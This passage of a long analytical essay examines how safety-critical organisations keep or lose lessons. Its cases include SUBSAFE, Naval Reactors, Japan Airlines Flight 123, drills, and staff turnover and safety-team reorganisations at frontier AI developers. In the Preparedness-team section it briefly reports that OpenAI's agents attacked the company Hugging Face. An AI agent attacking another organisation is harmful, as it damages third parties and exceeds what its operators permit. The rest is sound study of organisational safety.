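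Politicians face a similar problem with voters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, so a government that spent according to what wins votes would prepare far too little. The $15 figure is an average over past projects. The next dollar would probably prevent less damage, because sensible governments fund the best projects first, but it could prevent far less and still be worth spending. Voters also can't easily reward preparation they never hear about, and a new flood wall gets less coverage than a president handing out aid.

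American funding for outbreaks follows this pattern fairly closely. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly increased the money that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention passes to state and local health departments for emergency preparedness. According to Trust for America's Health, a group that campaigns for public health, this budget fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, the year the covid pandemic began. That is a cut of roughly half after inflation. Congress approved much larger sums once outbreaks had begun, including about $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. In February 2016 President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, and his administration paid for the early response with money left over from Ebola. Congress approved $1.1 billion that September, after most of the mosquito season had passed.

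Emergency money can buy vaccines and tests, but it comes too late to train the epidemiologists a health department already needs. The decline in funding since 2002 doesn't by itself prove that Congress was careless. Some of the early money may have gone on laboratories and equipment that departments had to buy only once, and funding in 2002 may have been unusually high because Americans were afraid of anthrax in their post.

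### When a small budget is a reasonable bet

Organisations can also spend too much on precautions. If the disaster in the first example had a yearly chance of 0.02 per cent and the precaution halved it, the company would be paying $10 million a year to prevent an average of $500,000 of harm. It would be right to refuse, and could spend the money on hazards that injure somebody every year. People who argue for more preparation tend to forget these other uses of the money, perhaps because ordinary accidents rarely lead to an inquiry.

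A recent disaster makes overspending more likely. A company that has had one in the past ten years and relies only on its own record will put the yearly chance at 10 per cent. If the true figure is 2 per cent, it will believe that halving the risk is worth $250 million a year, which is five times too much. In the button experiment, most of the students who had experienced the large loss at least as often as its probability implied were willing to pay to avoid it, and those who read about it were even more cautious. After an accident, managers have both a fresh memory of it and many reports to read. Something similar may have happened in American coal mining, where the output that mines gave up after a nearby disaster was worth an estimated two and a half times as much as the added safety.

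A clean record cannot show who is right, so it is easier to start from the break-even point. The precaution costs $10 million and the disaster $5 billion, so the precaution is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. If it halves the risk, it is worth having when the yearly risk is at least 0.4 per cent. Engineers may not be able to tell whether the risk is 1 per cent or 3, but they can often tell whether it is above 0.4 per cent from the failure rates of individual parts, the number of near misses and the experience of other companies.

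When even that is too hard, uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance at 0.1 per cent, another puts it at 4 per cent, and we can't tell who is right. The average is about 2 per cent, which makes the precaution worth about $50 million a year, almost all of it because the second expert might be right. That conclusion depends on taking the second expert seriously, and since anyone can make up a high number, the estimate has to come with reasons that other people can check.

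Whether the company is underinvesting also depends on whose losses it counted. If its managers would pay for the precaution if the company had to cover the full $5 billion, but refuse because it can lose only $500 million, it is underinvesting by Shavell's standard, even if the decision makes sense for its owners. To change that decision, a regulator would have to require the precaution or make the company pay for more of the harm.

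If managers would refuse to fund preparation either way, the reasons they gave at the time are worth examining. Managers who wrote down an estimate of the risk, explained why they thought the money would do more good elsewhere and said what would change their minds may have made a reasonable bet, even if the disaster happens the following year. A budget that shrinks steadily in quiet years is more suspicious if nobody has revised the estimate of the risk. There may be an innocent explanation, such as equipment that is now paid for, but somebody should be able to give it.

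Neglecting cheap precautions is the clearest sign that a company hasn't weighed the odds. An emergency drill that costs $50,000 a year is worth holding if it lowers the yearly chance of the $5 billion disaster by at least one in 100,000. If the owners can lose only $500 million, the drill is still worth holding for them if it lowers the chance by at least one in 10,000. A company that refuses to spend $10 million may have weighed the odds and found better uses for the money, but that is hard to believe of a company that has never held the drill or has let its list of emergency phone numbers go out of date.

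## How do safety-critical organisations keep lessons in use?

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Within two months the Navy had created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the officer in charge of the programme's technical requirements explained how SUBSAFE works, when Congress was considering how to reform NASA after the Columbia accident.

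In the Navy's reconstruction, a pipe joint gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard. Bryant (2018), in *Declassify the Thresher Data*, doubts that burst pipes were the underlying cause. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, based on files the Navy released from 2020, several factors contributed and SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss.

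### Evidence for every part

The programme covers only the structures, systems and parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Before a submarine may operate without restrictions, the Navy certifies its design, materials, fabrication and testing. However good the work, the Navy won't certify it without "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and test results, signed by the worker who did the job. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the work and restore it to its certified condition.

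These rules guard against the normalisation of deviance that affected the shuttle programme, because a SUBSAFE auditor checks each part against a written requirement, no matter how many dives the part has survived.

Managers under pressure can still drop a requirement, so the Navy divides the authority to do so among three parties. A programme manager handles cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop a certification until the problem is resolved. At NASA, José Garcia understood the purpose of the duplicate checks but could not save them. An engineer who shared his views and held the technical authority could have refused to approve their removal.

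The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation whose engineers independently verify that Air Force rockets are ready for launch. Those rockets failed on 2.9 per cent of launches, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets. Independent checking may explain some of the gap, but the Air Force may also have been flying more mature rockets.

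The Navy also requires the engineers and managers who oversee submarines to take training every year. They watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. This guards against dilution, because newcomers hear the story whether or not they ever meet a witness. *Thresher* veterans are now scarce. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* collects recollections and documents from people who helped to build the programme, because so few of those active in 1963 were left.

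Even so, the programme began to slip after about twenty years. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and the following year it set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies. Several parts covered by SUBSAFE had also failed. A panel of senior specialists then found that people had become complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Challenger accident in January 1986 added urgency. Judged by whether practice reverted, the Navy had started to forget, but it caught the problem by sending people to look for slippage while its submarines were still returning safely.

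### What the submarine record can show

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, so the Navy could say in 2003 that it had never lost a certified submarine.

If the old rate had continued, so few losses would have been almost impossible by chance. But the submarines of 1915 were far cruder than those of 1963, and the rate would probably have fallen anyway. How impressive the record is depends on how far it would have fallen (the table assumes that losses occur independently):

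| Rate of loss without SUBSAFE | Losses expected in 40 years | Chance of one loss or none |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3 years | 13 | 1 in 43,000 |
| One every 6 years | 7 | 1% |
| One every 10 years | 4 | 9% |
| One every 20 years | 2 | 41% |

So the record is good evidence that SUBSAFE works, unless submarines had already become several times safer by 1963. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the sixteen earlier losses include every kind of accident and SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery.

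The loss of Scorpion complicates SUBSAFE's record of never losing a certified submarine. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count her as covered by SUBSAFE and say that the Navy cut safety-critical work from her overhaul to get her back to sea during the Cold War. Sullivan told Congress that she was not certified and that the programme would not have prevented her loss. Both may be right about her status, since a submarine that missed the work would also have missed the certificate. But if the Navy did postpone the work, the record leaves out a submarine to which the Navy had not yet applied its own lesson.

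### Learning from other people's accidents

Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has never had a reactor accident, so it teaches its staff about accidents at other organisations. According to the Columbia board, it had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident since 1996. In May 2003, three months after losing Columbia, NASA sent 45 senior managers to the Navy's Challenger seminar. The board noted that NASA had not used any of its own past accidents to teach new engineers or future managers. Naval aviation has also used Challenger in training. NAVAIR describes two sessions at which Allan McDonald, who had managed the shuttle's solid rocket motor project, told the story of the accident to nearly 300 people.

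Naval Reactors also records why each technical requirement exists. This guards against the problem Kletz described, in which a manager asks what a precaution is for and nobody remembers. A manager can still abolish a requirement, but he has to argue against the recorded reason for it.

People also stay in the programme unusually long. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, given to the same inquiry by the programme's then director, says that the director serves for eight years and that his section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. An engineer who designs a component may be responsible for it years later. A small group of safety specialists serves as the programme's "corporate memory" and watches for colleagues starting to accept threats as normal. These practices guard against attrition, but few employers can offer such long careers. Elsewhere in the Navy, Sullivan's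 command faced an aging workforce and cuts. It hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and he doubted that it could maintain adequate technical support.

By 2003 Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.055 per cent on each reactor's yearly risk of an accident. With 103 reactors in service, a risk that high would mean an accident somewhere in the fleet every 18 years on average. The true risk is probably much lower, but even a record this long is not enough to prove that.

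### Wreckage for people who were not there

On 12 August 1985 Japan Airlines Flight 123 crashed into a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people aboard. Seven years earlier, Boeing technicians had wrongly repaired the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds air in at the rear of the cabin. Cracks spread from the repair, and the bulkhead burst on the 12,319th flight after it. The escaping air tore off much of the tail, and the pilots lost all hydraulic power.

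For the next two decades the airline kept most of the wreckage in a warehouse and used the bulkhead and flight recorders only in courses for maintenance technicians. In March 2005, after a series of errors, the government ordered the airline to improve its attitude to safety. Outside advisers recommended showing the wreckage to all staff, as some bereaved families had asked many years before, and the chief executive agreed. Ionides reported that the Safety Promotion Center would open on 24 April 2006.

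*Precious Lives (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that the director of Japan Airlines' Safety Promotion Center said 90 per cent of the airline's roughly 50,000 employees had never experienced an accident. The last fatal accident was Flight 123 in 1985, so the share of employees who had experienced one had fallen by about 9 per cent a year, more slowly than in the mines. It kept falling, and Arab News later reported that less than 4 per cent of employees had worked there in 1985 and more than a third had been born since the crash.

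New employees have to visit the centre whatever their job. They see the two halves of the bulkhead, crushed seats, watches that stopped at the moment of impact and farewell notes that passengers wrote as the aircraft came down. The visit is meant to give them something closer to a memory than a paragraph in a manual would. One technician wrote that he had thought his job was to maintain a machine, and now understood that it was to protect passengers' lives. His comment is evidence that the visit affected him, but weak evidence of how carefully he would work a year later. Some employees found the visit so upsetting that they feared losing confidence in their work, and in 2008 the airline added a second room on accidents in which safety measures had limited the harm.

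The families who remember the crash are getting older too. International Federation of Airworthiness' *Woman whose husband died in 1985 plane crash advocates safety* describes a 77-year-old widow who spoke to young safety staff for the first time in July 2025. According to 工藤 (Kudo, 2026), in *日航機事故の追悼メッセージ、JAL公式Facebookで途絶える*, the airline did not post a memorial message on Facebook in August 2026, after more than ten years of doing so, because it had reviewed how it used the account. Jiji Press' *御巣鷹の尾根へ慰霊登山* reports that the airline's president still attended that year's memorial service. Dropping the post may be a small step towards forgetting or just a change in publicity, and it is not evidence of how the airline maintains its aircraft.

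Wreckage can teach people why care matters, but not how to find a crack or evacuate a burning aircraft. At Japan Transocean Air (JTA), about 95 per cent of staff joined after the airline's worst accident. JTA's *A History of Reliability 58 Years of Safety and Assurance* describes how pilots, cabin crew and ground staff have practised evacuations since 2013. In January 2024 a Japan Airlines Airbus collided with a coastguard aircraft at Haneda and burned out, but all 379 people aboard the Airbus escaped. Japan Airlines' wreckage exhibits may have helped, but evacuation training is a more direct explanation for their escape.

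### Practising for something that hasn't happened

Drills give people experience of events they have not faced. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz set out the reasoning in a 1991 article, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*. An organisation that has had only one accident can learn more from it by studying it in more detail and asking people with different points of view to interpret it. It can also study near misses and hypothetical events. The danger is that people will agree on an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

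Drills also produce feedback. Suppose an emergency team would fail in three out of ten emergencies because nobody can find the right password. Five drills would have an 83 per cent chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.7⁵). A company that waits for a real emergency that comes once a century will probably never discover it.

How often people need to practise a skill depends on how fast they lose it. Most people who learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), for example, rarely use it. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned 244 people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 per cent of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 per cent of the three-month group, 21 per cent of the six-month group and 15 per cent of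 the yearly group. Only 26 people in the monthly group finished the trial, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so the monthly result may partly reflect unusually keen volunteers. Even so, a yearly refresher looks inadequate.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues' earlier review of experiments, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Recognising an underground heating or deciding to evacuate is mostly a mental task. If those skills fade at a similar rate, the two-year figure from the coal-mine data is too long a gap between drills.

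A drill prepares people only for emergencies that somebody has imagined. Kroll and colleagues recommend "premortems", in which a team assumes its project has already failed and explains why, which lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal. They also describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately break parts of a running computer system to practise restoring it. The method works well when operators can limit the damage, so they cannot practise some disasters at full scale.

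### Are reliable organisations good or lucky?

Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who helped develop the theory of high-reliability organisations, argued that good practice can keep serious accidents very rare. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later emphasised a "preoccupation with failure", meaning that staff treat small anomalies as information about the whole system. On this view, people can run dangerous technology safely for a long time if they look for trouble, check one another's work and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency.

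In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone does their job. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too fast for anyone to intervene. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for central control and rehearsed responses, and Perrow thought that an organisation could not do both at once.

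Extra safeguards can make a system less safe, because they add parts that can interact with the rest of it. Designers added a metal plate to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, even though no weapon had ever gone off by accident and safety practices appeared to be working well. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan also argued that organisations have reasons to hide such events, so a clean official record may partly reflect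 what people chose not to report.

The way researchers choose which organisations to study makes the problem worse. Imagine a hundred identical organisations, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. After thirty years, about 21 would have had no disaster. A researcher who visited only those 21 would find careful staff and strong traditions, without learning that the other 79 had them too. The aircraft-carrier researchers chose their ships for their good performance, and the Columbia board chose SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors for the same reason. Most of what we know about both programmes also comes from the officers who ran them.

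La Porte and his colleague Gene Rochlin replied that they had described how such organisations work and had never promised that those organisations would avoid accidents for ever. This answers part of the objection, but it also weakens the theory, since neither success nor an occasional disaster would be evidence against it. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness. A yearly risk of 5 per cent and one of 0.05 per cent both make an accident inevitable eventually, but the average wait is 20 years in the first case and 2,000 in the second, a difference that matters greatly to the people living nearby.

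The Columbia board sided with the reliability theorists on Perrow's dilemma about control. It thought good organisations could switch between central and local decision-making, and that the shuttle programme had lost this ability when engineers could not get their concerns about the foam to the managers in charge. It feared that managers who believed accidents were inevitable would accept risks they could have prevented. But it agreed with Perrow that extra layers of protection can cause new failures.

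Comparing organisations that use similar technology is a better test of safety practices than studying only the best of them. According to Reason (1997), a passenger's risk of being involved in a fatal accident in 1995 was 42 times higher on the worst airlines than on the best. He attributed most of the difference to safety culture. That seems too confident, because airlines also differ in the weather they fly in, the airports they use and the money they have, and fatal accidents are so rare that a single one can greatly change an airline's figure. But even if the way airlines are run explains only a small part of the gap, it still makes a real difference to safety.

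The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposes a way to settle the dispute, and Kroll and colleagues adopt it. She argues that added controls reduce risk when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it, but increase risk when people add them after each accident without such a model. Removing a hazard is better still, because it lowers both risk and complexity. It also leaves staff with less to remember. If a plant stops storing a poisonous gas, for example, they no longer need to know how to contain a leak of it.

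### Would these practices work at an AI developer?

Kroll and colleagues think the lessons of earlier disasters apply to AI and that the industry is ignoring them. They name six recurring problems: underestimating risk, rewarding output over safety, constantly rushing, discouraging bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and leaving operators to take the blame. They say AI developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety, and that the people who review safety lack the power to stop a release.

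The paper's examples show that these problems can occur in technology companies, but not how common they are. They include a medical algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were and a self-driving Uber that killed a cyclist. None involves a frontier AI developer facing a catastrophe, and the paper deliberately sets aside catastrophic risks from future systems. Because the paper starts with disasters and looks for their causes, it also doesn't show how many successful organisations were just as hurried. If AI companies never adopted these lessons, their problem is a failure to learn rather than forgetting.

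The paper's best evidence that software companies can change comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is an error budget. If managers agree that a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Senior managers can overrule them, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Much like the Navy's separate technical authority, the agreement protects a precaution by committing managers to it before a deadline puts them under pressure.

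However, outages happen often enough to measure against a monthly budget, and customers complain about them, whereas catastrophes are too rare to track this way. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method accepts some failure and depends on a company caring about its reputation for reliability.

Another difficulty is that the Navy's kind of certification would work poorly for AI models, because nobody understands them as well as engineers understand a pipe. The Navy can list the parts that keep water out and say how strong each must be, but a developer has no comparable list for a model whose behaviour comes from training. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's methods need to change for such systems. Even so, a developer does not have to understand a model fully to record why it adopted a precaution, give someone outside the product team the power to stop a release, or rehearse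 shutting the model down.

Rehearsals may matter more as staff come to trust the systems they use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good results can make people rely on an AI system too much, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They propose this as a framework and did not measure the effect, but it fits the experiments in which people learned the odds by clicking buttons. Occasionally planting an error would show whether staff still check the system's work.

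Competition is a more serious obstacle. The Columbia board considered SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure, and Bowman said his programme asked for more time or money when it needed them. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The Navy was also in a race, and Thresher's inspectors worked under orders not to delay her. But after she sank, the Navy could limit the depth of all its submarines at once. No AI developer can slow its competitors that way, so the practices most likely to survive commercial pressure are those that take little time, such as teaching new staff about past accidents.

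The work at AI companies also changes every few months, but safety rules can change too. The Navy changed SUBSAFE's requirements 37 times in their first eleven years, or about once every three and a half months, before putting them into a single manual in 1974. Its engineers could do this because the purpose of the requirements stayed the same and because a hull lasts for decades. An AI developer, by contrast, would need to check with each new model whether an old precaution still works, and its engineers would know what to check if the reason for the precaution were written down.

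## How fast do staff and safety teams change at frontier AI developers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, according to the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, which implies fewer than about 1,060 employees then. Outside estimates can be inaccurate. The data firm Revelio Labs put the end-2024 figure at 1,314, about a quarter above that limit, according to Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026).

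Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If OpenAI does reach 8,000, the people who were there in March will make up at most 56 per cent of its staff.

Recent figures for Google DeepMind cover technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Their number had grown by about 27 per cent a year at DeepMind, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is close to the growth reported in the prospectus, which was fivefold in 21 months, or about 150 per cent a year.

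### How many people leave?

The most widely quoted retention figures are estimates by SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, based on public profiles. SignalFire (2025) describes a database of more than 650 million people. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The share was 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly attrition is about 11 per cent at Anthropic, 12 per cent at DeepMind, 18 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at Meta (one minus the square root of each two-year share).

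SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9 per cent for engineers and 13 per cent for sales staff and designers at twelve large technology companies. AI developers therefore seem to lose staff a little faster than large technology companies, but far more slowly than the mining industry (37 per cent) or American employers in general (43 per cent). The comparison is rough because the figures for AI developers cover only people in their first two years, who may be more likely to leave than longer-serving colleagues.

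The retention figures are also old, as they describe people who joined by early 2023, and SignalFire's 2026 report has no newer ones for individual developers. People can also be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles. TechRepublic names two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but had not updated theirs. Meta's figure probably covers the whole company, including staff who work on its social networks, because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately.

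Hiring figures provide a rough check on the retention figures. If a company grows by a fraction g in a year and hires r people for each one who leaves, the number who leave is g/(r − 1) of its starting staff. Zeki found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 technical staff for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. With the growth rates above, that gives yearly losses of about 7 and 21 per cent, not far from the 11 and 18 per cent that the retention figures imply. But Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* cites a SignalFire ratio of only 2.68 engineers hired for each one Anthropic lost. At the same growth rate, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 90 per cent of its starting staff every year, which can't be reconciled with SignalFire's finding that four-fifths of Anthropic's recruits stay for two years. Either one of the ratios is wrong or Zeki and SignalFire are counting different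 people.

### Who would remember an event from two years ago?

The only inputs to the witness formula from the section on turnover are attrition and growth. The table combines SignalFire's retention figures with Zeki's growth rates for technical staff, and includes a mine with a workforce of constant size for comparison.

| | Leave each year | Yearly growth | Share of staff who were there two years ago |
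|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 152% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 97% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 48% |
| Mine with typical turnover | 37% | none | 40% |

By this estimate, the share of staff who were working there at the time of an accident would fall more than twice as fast at Anthropic or OpenAI as at a mine, even though people leave the mine much faster. Growth accounts for nearly all of the fall. If nobody had left Anthropic in those two years, people who were there at the start would still make up only 16 per cent of its staff.

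The figure for Anthropic is fairly robust. It rises to 17 per cent if we apply the same retention rate to the whole company and use Revelio's estimate of 1,155 staff in the third quarter of 2024, which is probably too high. Either way, about 700 to 900 people who were there in September 2024 would still be there, so anyone who knows to ask one of them could find one.

DeepMind's figure is much less certain. Its hires per departure fell from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio alone doesn't show whether hiring slowed, which would raise the share of staff who remember an event, or departures increased, which would lower it.

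Company averages can also hide the loss of a small team, and a company's memory of a safety lesson may depend on such a team. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and 13 have since left, according to Zeki. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work within a year. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and only three were still at the company in 2025.

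### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change publicly, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and in spring 2025 wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a health care team. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026.

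In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining", according to *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (Dent, 2026). *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both sides.

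OpenAI denies it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters if risks combine, for instance when a model that is good at breaking into computers also helps to build its successor. A single team would be more likely to notice this, though a head of safety who hears from all three leaders could notice it too.

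The change may also be smaller than headlines suggested. When Candela stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken charge of governance under Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. Its leaders were to serve one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh views.

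Officers on aircraft carriers also rotate quickly, but crews practise all day and newcomers overlap with people who know the ship. A committee that judges whether a new model is too dangerous to release gets far less practice. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

None of the three heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team seems to have led it for a full year, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years. But these changes of leader don't show that OpenAI forgot anything. OpenAI also founded the team as a precaution, not in response to an accident.

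OpenAI's decision to drop a promise about safety testing may be a case of forgetting. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to perform better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. A model may seem harmless only because nobody has trained it for the task, so a developer has good reason to run such tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the second version, in April 2025, no longer included the promise. This is forgetting only if OpenAI had been running the tests and stopped without remembering what they were for.

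One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. This is one person's recollection, but low turnover would not solve the problem it describes, because staff cannot remember commitments they never heard about.

### Other teams and other developers

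OpenAI has closed at least three other teams concerned with safety or its mission. In May 2024 it disbanded Superalignment, which worked on how to safely build AI more capable than humans, and the team's two leaders left. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, the company's adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned after more than six years, and other departments absorbed his AGI Readiness team.

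OpenAI created the third, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. It later disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

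Journalists have followed OpenAI's safety teams closely, while a company that reorganises quietly would not appear in press reports of closures. Those reports therefore cannot show whether OpenAI dissolves safety teams more often than its rivals do.

The reported changes at other developers are mostly in research and leadership. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman. That month its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to start a company. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that more researchers were leaving to start their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Group departures like these are the most likely to erase knowledge. At xAI, none of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026, according to the website TensorFeed, a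 weaker source than a company filing.

### What could make up for the turnover?

OpenAI might reasonably argue that a specialist in biological risk is more useful working among the people who train the models than in a separate team whose reports those people may not read. NASA's managers, for example, preferred to ask a colleague rather than search a database of lessons. A specialist on the training team can also object to a plan while it is still easy to change.

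But specialists also need independence. The Navy protects it with a separate technical authority, and NASA's safety staff lacked it before the loss of Columbia. If OpenAI's specialists answer to the head of safety on whether a model is safe enough to release, they may be both close to the work and independent of it. The merger of safety with research makes their independence harder to judge, because one vice-president is now responsible for both.

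People who change employers take lessons with them. Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three competitors: Anthropic (25 per cent), Meta (21 per cent) and OpenAI (14 per cent). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Scandinaro took what he had learned at Anthropic to OpenAI. The industry may therefore hold some of its memory collectively, much as the Navy does across its fleet.

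But staff move unevenly between developers. Fortune (2025) reports SignalFire's estimate that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Engineers can therefore carry lessons from DeepMind to Anthropic fairly easily, but lessons learned at Anthropic will spread slowly this way because so few people leave. A naval officer also moves to a similar ship in a service that wants him to share what he knows, whereas an engineer who joins a competitor may have promised not to discuss the kind of failure her new colleagues should hear about.

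Founders can also provide continuity. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company in April 2026, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that they will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing. Unlike José Garcia at NASA, they can protect a precaution if they remember why it exists. However, in a company of 5,300 people, most decisions to drop a check will never reach them. OpenAI has kept fewer of its founders, with Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman leaving in 2024.

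### Do AI agents preserve knowledge or erode it?

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work at Anthropic. According to Rai, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. By August, agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in research, according to an Anthropic Institute report cited in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

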